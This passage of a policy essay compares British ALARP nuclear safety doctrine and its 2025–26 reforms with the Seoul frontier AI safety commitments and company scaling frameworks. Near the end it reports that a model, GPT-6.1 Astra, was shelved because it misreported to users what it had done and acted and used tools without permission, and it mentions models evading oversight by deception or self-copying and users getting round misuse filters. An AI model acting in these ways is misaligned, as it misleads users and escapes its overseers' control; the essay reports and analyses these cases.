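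Such an argument usually fails. ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice provides, and it does not let a dutyholder use cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably as good. No one may use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. If most similar plants have the measure, the operator has to keep it regardless of the result of the cost-benefit analysis.

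A measure that goes beyond good practice is the harder case. The forward test would not have required the operator to install it, so it seems odd to make the operator keep it. But removing it calls for some caution, because the calculation depends on an estimate of a rare event. If the estimate is too low, an operator who removes the measure puts other people in danger, while one who keeps it loses nothing. However, if companies can never remove safety measures they have added, the standard can only rise.

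### Whether the disproportion has to be gross

In the worked example, the word "gross" raises the most an operator must spend from £10,000, the strictly proportionate amount, to £100,000. According to Fingleton, judges before *Edwards* asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and "gross" came in with later cases.

The Supreme Court returned to the point in 2011 in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group*. Mrs Baker had worked in a knitting factory and lost some of her hearing. She claimed compensation from her employer, partly under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. In paragraph 84, Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. According to *Factory fit*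 in Solicitors Journal, the disproportion required after the case "need not be gross". The justices all agreed that the employer still has to prove the defence.

Lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's comment binds other courts, and Fingleton reports both opinions without choosing. The comment has some weight, because Lord Mance was in the majority in the country's highest court. But *Baker* was a civil claim under an older statute, not a prosecution under the 1974 Act. The comment may also have been unnecessary to the result, in which case it would not be binding. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, explains that the court decided by three to two that employers should be judged by the knowledge and standards of their time. An official code of 1972 had recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels, and an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s. On that view, Mrs Baker's employer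 had not breached its duty and didn't need the defence of reasonable practicability. Woods discusses the case as one about noise and does not mention gross disproportion.

Regulators kept using the gross disproportion test after *Baker*. In October 2025, fourteen years after the ruling, ONR still cited *Edwards* and later cases in telling its inspectors that a dutyholder has met the duty only when the sacrifice needed to reduce risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

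### Vagueness and over-caution

The uncertainty about one word is part of a larger complaint that nobody can tell in advance what the duty requires. The engineer Melchers objected in *On the ALARP approach to risk management* (2001) that key words in the doctrine were open to interpretation, and he also questioned it on moral and practical grounds. Nuclear companies have more recently made a similar complaint to officials, according to the UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025). They said they struggled to know when "enough evidence is enough", which sometimes led them to choose over-conservative designs or do extra analysis.

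Fingleton thinks the uncertainty leads to more and more precautions, and calls this a ratchet. A dutyholder who is unsure what the regulator wants usually adds another precaution, because that takes less effort than arguing against it, and the regulator has little reason to object. The extra precaution then appears in the safety case for the newest plant, inspectors and designers come to regard it as good practice, and the next dutyholder treats it as compulsory.

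His two main examples come from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE wanted to build in Britain. The design put the pool for used fuel on the operating deck, as is normal for this type of reactor. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B as good practice, although Sizewell B is a different type of reactor. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense. The company also added costly air filters to two ventilation systems, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Fingleton also gives a counterexample, in which the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less onerous earthquake protection at a new facility.

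These cases are good evidence that people have applied the duty badly, but weaker evidence that the legal test is wrong. Fingleton himself describes the alternatives for the fuel pool as "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test did not require them. It probably did not require the filters either. Removing "gross" from the law would not have helped a company that was unwilling to argue with its regulator. Readers also can't check the cases, because the taskforce kept the supporting evidence confidential so that people would speak openly.

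Fingleton's criticism of ONR's numerical targets is stronger, because anyone can follow the calculation. Radiation experts assume that each sievert of dose adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses. Dividing HSE's lower boundary of 1 in 1,000,000 a year by 5 per cent per sievert gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR adopted as its lower level for people outside a nuclear site. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR's defenders answer that inspectors use the figure only to decide when to stop asking companies to do more. Fingleton replies that ONR called it an "objective" and that companies design to it.

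ONR accepts part of the complaint and says it knows of cases in which companies or regulators interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate results. *A new path for nuclear*, a British Safety Council magazine article, says people push ALARP to its limit in nuclear work because they fear the consequences of a failure so much.

Defenders of the duty, including the UK Government, think it has to be vague to be flexible. The results also support the duty. Fingleton describes the nuclear industry's safety record as excellent and says that most of the organisations he consulted stressed how much people in the UK and abroad trust the regulators.

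There is also a reasonable argument for requiring the disproportion to be "gross". The company that creates a risk usually estimates both the risk and the cost of reducing it, and it saves money if the measure is judged too expensive. The people exposed to the risk gain nothing from that saving. Weighting the comparison towards safety makes allowance for estimates that favour the company. This supports a factor above 1, but doesn't show that it should be 10.

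### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

All the recent reforms came after the Seoul summit in May 2024. Anyone who borrowed from the British doctrine at that time would have found the gross disproportion test in the regulators' guidance and HSE's boundaries still in use at nuclear sites.

Fingleton published his review in November 2025 and proposed two changes to the doctrine. The first would make the government, not the regulators, responsible for defining tolerable risk in the nuclear sector, because the definition involves a judgement about how society values the benefits of nuclear power. Under the second, ministers would direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. A dutyholder whose risks were at or below that level could then normally assume it had done enough, which it cannot do now.

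The second change would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". Regulations would list the relevant factors: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could do and to how many people, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". The last factor would be new. It would let a nuclear developer argue that a precaution is disproportionate because it would stop a useful power station from going ahead. The present test excludes that argument. *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the proposed test as substantively identical to one in the firm's own submission, so the firm had an interest in the outcome.

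The government first addressed working habits. On 26 November 2025 it published one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, written with the industry and regulators. Under the overarching principle, companies and regulators should consider all the relevant risks together and concentrate on actual harm. Three of the supporting principles concern attitudes, such as keeping an open mind about how a company demonstrates ALARP. Three concern communication, including early contact between company and regulator, and the other three concern procedures, such as respecting earlier decisions and providing a route to a second opinion. The government says the principles impose no new requirements, but they do allow a company to rely on rough estimates, or on good practice alone, where that suits the size of the risk.

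In its full response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK Government promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear industry uses the TOR framework. The panel was to report by June 2026 and would consider, among other things, whether to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP, so the government had not yet committed to that proposal. The government ruled out changes to the legal dose limits and to the assumption that even small doses carry some risk.

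The government was less clear about gross disproportion. In the main text of its response, it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests the phrase would survive. But in the annex, it promised to clarify the legal definition of "proportionality", having regard to the suggestions of Fingleton, who wanted the phrase removed. The government also stated the existing test the wrong way round, as a duty to take a measure unless the *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to the cost. Taken literally, that would excuse an employer from the measures that do the most good for the least money. The government planned to consult industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026 and settle the changes by the end of the year. In a statement to Parliament, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers said that the clarification would not reduce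 protection for workers or the public. That is hard to reconcile with a test that requires less spending on the same risk, unless the spending it removes was not improving safety.

ONR (2026) then consulted from 27 July to 18 September on its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain its numerical targets. ONR proposed to rename the targets "risk indicators" and their lower levels "Regulatory Focus Levels", to make clear that they direct inspectors' attention and are not goals for companies. When a plant meets a focus level, inspectors should not ask for further improvements. ONR also proposed to raise several figures. For normal operation, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for people outside the site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 for employees who don't work directly with radiation.

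On the same assumption about radiation and cancer, 0.1 millisieverts a year corresponds to an annual risk of death of 5 in 1,000,000, five times HSE's lower boundary. The figure for employees corresponds to 25 in 1,000,000. Both are well below the upper limits. The legal duty to reduce doses further would still apply, but an inspector would not press for further reductions for a nuclear site's neighbours, even though HSE places their level of risk in the tolerable region.

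ONR published these figures before the expert panel had reported. It said in July that it would update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings and that it intended to publish the final principles by the end of 2026. The findings were still outstanding two months later. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the government's clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR had meanwhile published a policy on good practice, in which it stressed that the law does not prescribe good practice.

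The government had set up a separate panel to oversee the reforms, and the panel had met by July (ONR, *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*, 2026). In September, ONR and the Environment Agency sent the Chancellor their plans for faster decisions (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The government's deadline for the whole programme is still the end of 2027. Bradstock repeated that date on 21 November but noted concern about delays (*UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

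Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex oppose the programme. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), nuclear-news' repost of an October policy brief, they argue that the case for deregulation rests on assumption instead of evidence. They accuse the government of playing down safety risks and of never comparing nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. The taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given, so its review cannot rebut the criticism about alternatives.

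None of this changes the TOR framework for other industries. HSE is keeping its principles, and the UK Government told the expert panel not to consider changes to HSE's framework or its numerical boundaries. If ministers redefine the legal test for nuclear employers alone, "reasonably practicable" could require different levels of spending at a nuclear station and a nearby chemical works.

The United States has been reconsidering a related rule, under which nuclear operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The rule comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which adds that operators should consider economic and social factors. ONR regards it as broadly equivalent to ALARP, although the international version has no test of gross disproportion. Fingleton cites a US executive order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a sign that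 the country intends to move away from both ALARA and the assumption that every dose carries some risk. In July 2026 a US think tank, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), made the milder recommendation of assessing whether the standard is worth keeping. On 26 November the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, asked the international commission and national regulators for a simpler approach to very low doses that is proportionate to the risk.

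## What "intolerable" means in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments contain no test of gross disproportion and don't define "intolerable". Readers have to infer the word's meaning from the first five of the eight paragraphs and a footnote on thresholds.

### One threshold, drawn by the company

Under paragraph II, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Because the company sets the thresholds, it decides which risks are intolerable, though the text doesn't say so explicitly. The company should consult trusted outsiders and respect the relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk. Nobody else has to approve the thresholds, whereas in the UK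 the regulator, HSE, set the upper limits itself.

The footnote, which AGORA reproduces at the end of the text, lets a company define a threshold by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The only condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. One company could write "the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent", and another "the model adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass poisoning". Both would satisfy the footnote, but it would be hard to tell which company was being more cautious.

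The commitments require only one threshold for each risk, though a company may set separate thresholds for, say, biological weapons and cyberattacks. HSE sets two, with a duty to keep reducing risk between them. Paragraph V comes closest to that duty. Companies promise to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and to look for additional safeguards "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". Once a company is confident that a risk is below the threshold, it doesn't have to reduce it further, even if doing so would cost little. The only test that weighs drawbacks against benefits is in paragraph VII, and it applies to publishing information. A company may keep information secret if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

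Under paragraph IV, a company whose model crosses the threshold first follows a process it has set out in advance. Its promise not to develop or deploy the model applies only "in the extreme", if no safeguards can bring the residual risk below the threshold. HSE also gives an operator the chance to modify an activity before ruling it out. Paragraph IV is stricter in one respect, because it has no exceptions like HSE's for emergency crews or old nuclear stores.

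But the preamble gives companies much more freedom. It allows their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this allows companies to change their promise to stop.

### Whether the risk is intolerable before or after safeguards

The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" can be read in two ways. The threshold could be a trigger, the point at which a model would pose an intolerable risk if the company did nothing, so that reaching it obliges the company to add safeguards. Or it could be a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are working.

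The wording of paragraph II suggests a trigger, since "would be" describes what happens without adequate safeguards. Paragraphs III to V suggest a limit, because companies keep risks "within" or "below" the thresholds and paragraph IV mentions residual risks. The UK government also seems to have had a limit in mind when it announced that the frameworks would explain how companies would ensure "thresholds are not surpassed".

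Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Without safeguards, releasing it would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills many people. The company's filters stop 98 per cent of attempts to misuse it, which cuts the added chance to 1 in 50,000. Later, users find a way round the filters, which then stop only half of the attempts. The table compares a threshold triggered by the capability alone with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the added chance.

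| State of the model | Added yearly chance of an attack | Threshold as a trigger | Threshold as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | Crossed: the company must add safeguards | Crossed: the company may not release the model |
| Filters stop 98 per cent of attempts | 1 in 50,000 | Still crossed: the company may release the model if it considers the filters adequate | Not crossed: the company may release the model |
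| Filters stop half of attempts | 1 in 2,000 | Still crossed: the company must decide whether the filters are still adequate | Crossed again: the company must repair the filters or withdraw the model |

With strong filters, the company may release the model whether the threshold is a trigger or a limit. If it is a trigger, the model still exceeds it, because a filter blocks dangerous answers without removing the model's ability to produce them. Release then depends on whether the safeguards are "adequate", and the commitments set no separate standard for that. If the threshold is a limit on residual risk, it is itself the standard, but the company has to estimate that risk, which is much harder than testing what a model can do.

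The two readings are also difficult to combine. If a company defines its threshold as a capability and then applies paragraph IV literally, it can never release a model with that capability, however good the filters are. On a more charitable interpretation, the threshold is the amount of risk that a model with the capability would pose without protection. In the example, that amount is 1 in 1,000, so filters that stopped just 1 per cent of attempts would bring the model below the threshold, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

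HSE uses "intolerable" for the level of risk with existing precautions in place. At Canvey Island, for example, ministers judged the risk that remained after the operators' improvements. This matches the reading of the threshold as a limit. But even if the 1 in 50,000 in the example were below HSE's upper limit, HSE would still ask whether a better filter was reasonably practicable. HSE came closer to treating the threshold as a trigger when it described 2-naphthylamine as intolerable, because the chemical was banned for lack of any control that people could trust.

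OpenAI released a model in a similar position, Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards, then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first.

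OpenAI therefore used its threshold as a trigger. When it tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate measures one safeguard, and the residual risk also depends on the other safeguards, how many people try, and how much damage a successful attacker could do.

### "Severe" in the Ministerial Statement

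On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, the 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds. Their agreement is in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which contains neither "intolerable" nor "unacceptable". The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations".

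This has the same conditional form as paragraph II, and here the threshold is clearly a trigger. The ministers wrote that assessing the risk may involve measuring what a model could do "in context and without appropriate mitigations". They were concerned that a model might help with chemical or biological weapons, or that it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

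"Severe" describes how serious a risk is, whereas "intolerable" is a judgement that nobody should have to accept it. The companies' text uses both words, so a risk can be severe without being intolerable. The ministers did not go on to judge any risk intolerable. They recognised that governments have a role in establishing frameworks for managing the risks, but they did not write that anyone should stop developing a model that reached a threshold. The companies' voluntary promise was therefore firmer on this point than the governments' statement. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

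### The words companies use instead

METR's December 2025 comparison quotes nine companies' descriptions of their thresholds, and none of the quoted passages contains "intolerable" or "unacceptable". Google DeepMind comes closest to the ministers' wording, defining its thresholds as capability levels at which, "absent mitigation measures", a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Amazon's thresholds are capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical risk.

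Other companies describe what their safeguards must achieve. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches its "critical risk threshold" if it can't mitigate the risk. A model reaches this threshold if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified. These scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people learning to carry out complex laboratory work for a biological weapon, are the kind of specific examples that paragraph II requests.

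Outsiders tend to describe the frameworks and thresholds in terms of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" risk. METR says the frameworks are meant to keep risks at "an acceptable level", and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the thresholds as points where risks would be "unacceptable". HSE avoided calling a risk "acceptable" if it still wanted the operator to reduce it. The looser usage fits the Seoul text, which does not require risks below the threshold to be reduced further.

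METR also found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, but only six frameworks had conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined what the same twelve companies had committed to. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Thresholds come under analysis and evaluation.

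The researchers scored each company on each criterion, from 0 per cent if its framework did not mention the matter to 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. They scored wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
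| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, but they would improve least in that area.

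Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. A verbal description, such as a scenario, could have earned some credit, but many companies relied on terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. That falls short of the Seoul footnote, which requires thresholds whose breach can be assessed. xAI set specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results in cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

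The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational because nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades. The researchers also assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company with good unpublished procedures would score poorly. A company could also get credit for having a threshold even if it was set far too high. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

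The finding about vague wording is more robust than the ranking, because readers can check it against the frameworks. Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises only to keep risks "acceptable", a prosecutor will find it hard to show that the company broke its promise.

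### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

Stelling and colleagues assessed an Anthropic framework that the company has since replaced. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment was close to paragraph IV of the Seoul text.

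Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

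Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a blog post. The company had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also doubted that any company could defend itself alone against the most capable state hackers.

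Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risk that remains after its safeguards and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. The company may also argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, keeps this structure.

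In HSE's scheme, an operator can't use the ordinary benefits of its product to justify a risk above the upper limit. Anthropic's argument is more like ONR's exception for old nuclear stores, where the danger would remain even if work stopped. But the waste in those stores already exists, while a new AI model adds to the danger unless a competitor would have built something at least as dangerous anyway. ONR also requires a clear plan to reduce the risk, whereas Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it says are "not hard commitments".

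In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the earlier pledge was never absolute. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, though, they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

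In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. It is harder to show that Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments, because it published the change and its reasons, as the preamble requires. A company can apparently give up the central promise of paragraph IV and still comply with the text.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

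OpenAI had already made part of its policy depend on competitors. According to Fortune (2025), it said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one. Its earlier policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

In September 2026, however, the company cancelled a release because of its own safety tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission,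 and sometimes used external tools even when this might be unsafe.

No regulator ordered the decision, so it is good evidence that a company can hold itself to a voluntary standard at some commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that the Seoul thresholds work. Jain's reported reasons concerned the model's behaviour compared with its predecessor, and she did not mention a capability threshold or a level of intolerable risk. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had cleared GPT-6 Astra for release although that model had met the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. The published capability thresholds alone gave little reason to expect OpenAI to release Astra and shelve the other model.

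## Evidence that the wording came from British doctrine, and evidence for other sources

The argument that the Seoul commitments draw on British safety doctrine has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The British government helped to lead the drafting.
2. It had already used ALARP in its guidance on AI.
3. The commitments use HSE's word, "intolerable".
4. Therefore, the commitments draw on HSE.

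All three premises are at least partly true, but they don't establish the conclusion. The same government had spent months promoting responsible scaling, a newer idea it shared with AI companies and researchers. That idea explains much more of the text than HSE's doctrine does.

### Who wrote the commitments

The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the commitments from the companies. In the same announcement, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, described them as "established" by the companies "in collaboration with" the two governments. Both accounts give several parties a say, and the announcement doesn't name a drafter. The British government clearly helped lead the process, but we can't tell from this who chose the word "intolerable".

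The announcement describes the commitments as building on agreements made at Bletchley and on other existing commitments, such as those AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct for AI developers. It does not list HSE among these sources. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, said the commitments were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms" for AI. Anna Makanju of OpenAI mentioned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the kind of practice the commitments would spread.

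Part of the Seoul text can be traced to earlier company commitments. According to a British government paper of October 2023, many leading companies had committed in July to six practices: attacking their own models to find weaknesses, sharing information, securing the models against theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, labelling AI-generated material, and researching the risks. The Seoul preamble, which AGORA reproduces, lists all six in the same order without crediting the White House. The drafters therefore reused earlier commitments without citing them, so the lack of a reference to HSE is weak evidence that they didn't draw on its documents. But the matching lists make this reuse traceable, and there is no similar match with HSE's documents.

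Ministers' statements don't link the wording to British doctrine either. In November 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, reported to the House of Commons on the Bletchley summit, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She said she had been advocating "responsible capability scaling", which she compared to a smoke alarm for AI developers. She mentioned neither HSE nor ALARP. At the end of the Seoul summit, she summarised the companies' promise as "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Her summary describes an upper limit on risk but no duty to keep reducing risk below it.

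A written parliamentary question in July 2025 was about how the government would make sure that companies honoured the commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The question did not cover where the wording came from.

No drafter or official is known to have confirmed that anyone worked from an HSE document. Internal drafts, emails or a participant's memoirs could still settle the question. Until such evidence appears, the only way to test for derivation is to compare the texts.

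### The government's October 2023 paper

The best evidence for a British source is *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley summit. It describes nine processes that a frontier AI company might adopt. The UK Government had asked several leading companies to explain their policies in the same nine areas, with responsible capability scaling listed first.

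Under that heading, DSIT suggested that a company should:

- assess a model's risks before developing it and before deploying it, and keep monitoring them;
- set "risk thresholds" in advance to limit how much risk it will accept;
- commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and reassess the residual risk once they are in place;
- adapt the safeguards to each stage, from internal use to public release;
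- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards aren't ready;
- share its risk assessments with governments and other AI companies;
- make named people accountable, and let outsiders verify that it follows its policy.

ALARP appears in DSIT's advice on residual risk. DSIT wrote that a company may use "risk acceptance criteria" to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, and that such criteria are standard in many other fields and can be quantitative or qualitative. It gave the example of a company accepting a risk only after reducing it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

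Less than seven months before Seoul, the department in charge of Britain's AI summits offered the British legal test to some of the companies that later signed. It applied the test to residual risk, as HSE does. A company that followed the advice and adopted the example would have had two of the main parts of HSE's scheme, a limit on risk and a duty to reduce the remaining risk.

However, DSIT offered ALARP only as an example of a criterion that companies "may" use. It cited no HSE document for it and did not explain gross disproportion. It described the whole paper as a "potential menu" and warned against reading it as government policy. It also wrote of *accepting* a risk that is ALARP, where HSE would speak of tolerating it. That looser usage suggests that the writer knew ALARP as a common risk-management term and may not have had HSE's doctrine in mind.

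The table compares the paper's advice on responsible capability scaling with the Seoul text.

| Topic | October 2023 paper | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Thresholds that limit "acceptable risk" | Thresholds at which risks are "intolerable" |
| Detecting a breach | Observers with the same information should agree | It should be possible to assess a breach |
| Outside input | Consult stakeholders, including governments | Seek input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate |
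| Residual risk | Reassess it after adding safeguards | Proceed only if it would stay below the threshold |
| Inadequate safeguards | Prepare to pause | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy |
| Informing governments | When a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment | Share details too sensitive to publish, as appropriate |
| ALARP | One possible test for accepting residual risk | Absent |

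Every row except the last, ALARP, has a counterpart at Seoul, so the paper is a plausible source for the paragraphs on thresholds. But ALARP is the row that would connect the commitments to HSE. DSIT's advice on scaling includes the ALARP duty, but it describes the risks marked by its thresholds as "unacceptable" and never uses the Seoul text's word, "intolerable". If a drafter had taken both the duty and the word from HSE, one would expect to find them together somewhere.

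The reason ALARP is missing from the Seoul text is unknown. The companies may have objected to an open-ended duty, or the drafters may have cut examples to keep the text short. Perhaps nobody proposed it, so its absence doesn't show that anyone rejected it.

Some people in the debate had connected AI thresholds with HSE before Seoul. *Responsible Scaling*, a March 2024 paper by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with DSIT's paper. It suggested that companies base their thresholds on the limits that other industries use for accidents with many deaths, and cited HSE's among them. It also borrowed the idea of a "maximum" level of risk and a lower, "broadly acceptable" one.

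This shows that HSE's ideas were in circulation two months before the summit, but not that the drafters used them. The researchers had found HSE's figure in a 2016 survey of limits in several countries. They proposed applying such limits to a model's risk before safeguards, whereas HSE considers the risk that remains after them. They also listed the eight of DSIT's 27 detailed recommendations that they considered essential to reducing catastrophic risk, and ALARP was not among them. If specialists who were already citing HSE passed over ALARP, a drafter could easily have done the same.

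GovAI's paper on risk thresholds explicitly made the comparison with ALARP and traced ALARP to the 1974 Act. But the paper came out in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, so it is not evidence of what the drafters intended.

### Responsible scaling

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea of responsible scaling in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. Such a policy, as METR described it, specifies which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. METR wanted each policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, the response when a model passes a limit, and accountability.

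METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If it couldn't prevent the misuse, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't protect the weights, it should secure them as well as possible and stop developing models with such capabilities until its security improved.

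This explains several features of the Seoul text that HSE's doctrine doesn't: thresholds defined by what a model can do, the phrase "unless adequately mitigated", security for unreleased model weights, and a promise to stop development as well as release. METR also asked companies not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way, and the Seoul preamble similarly requires them to publish changes and give reasons.

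Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before METR's post. It defined "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic then had to meet stricter security and deployment standards, and it promised to pause whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to meet them.

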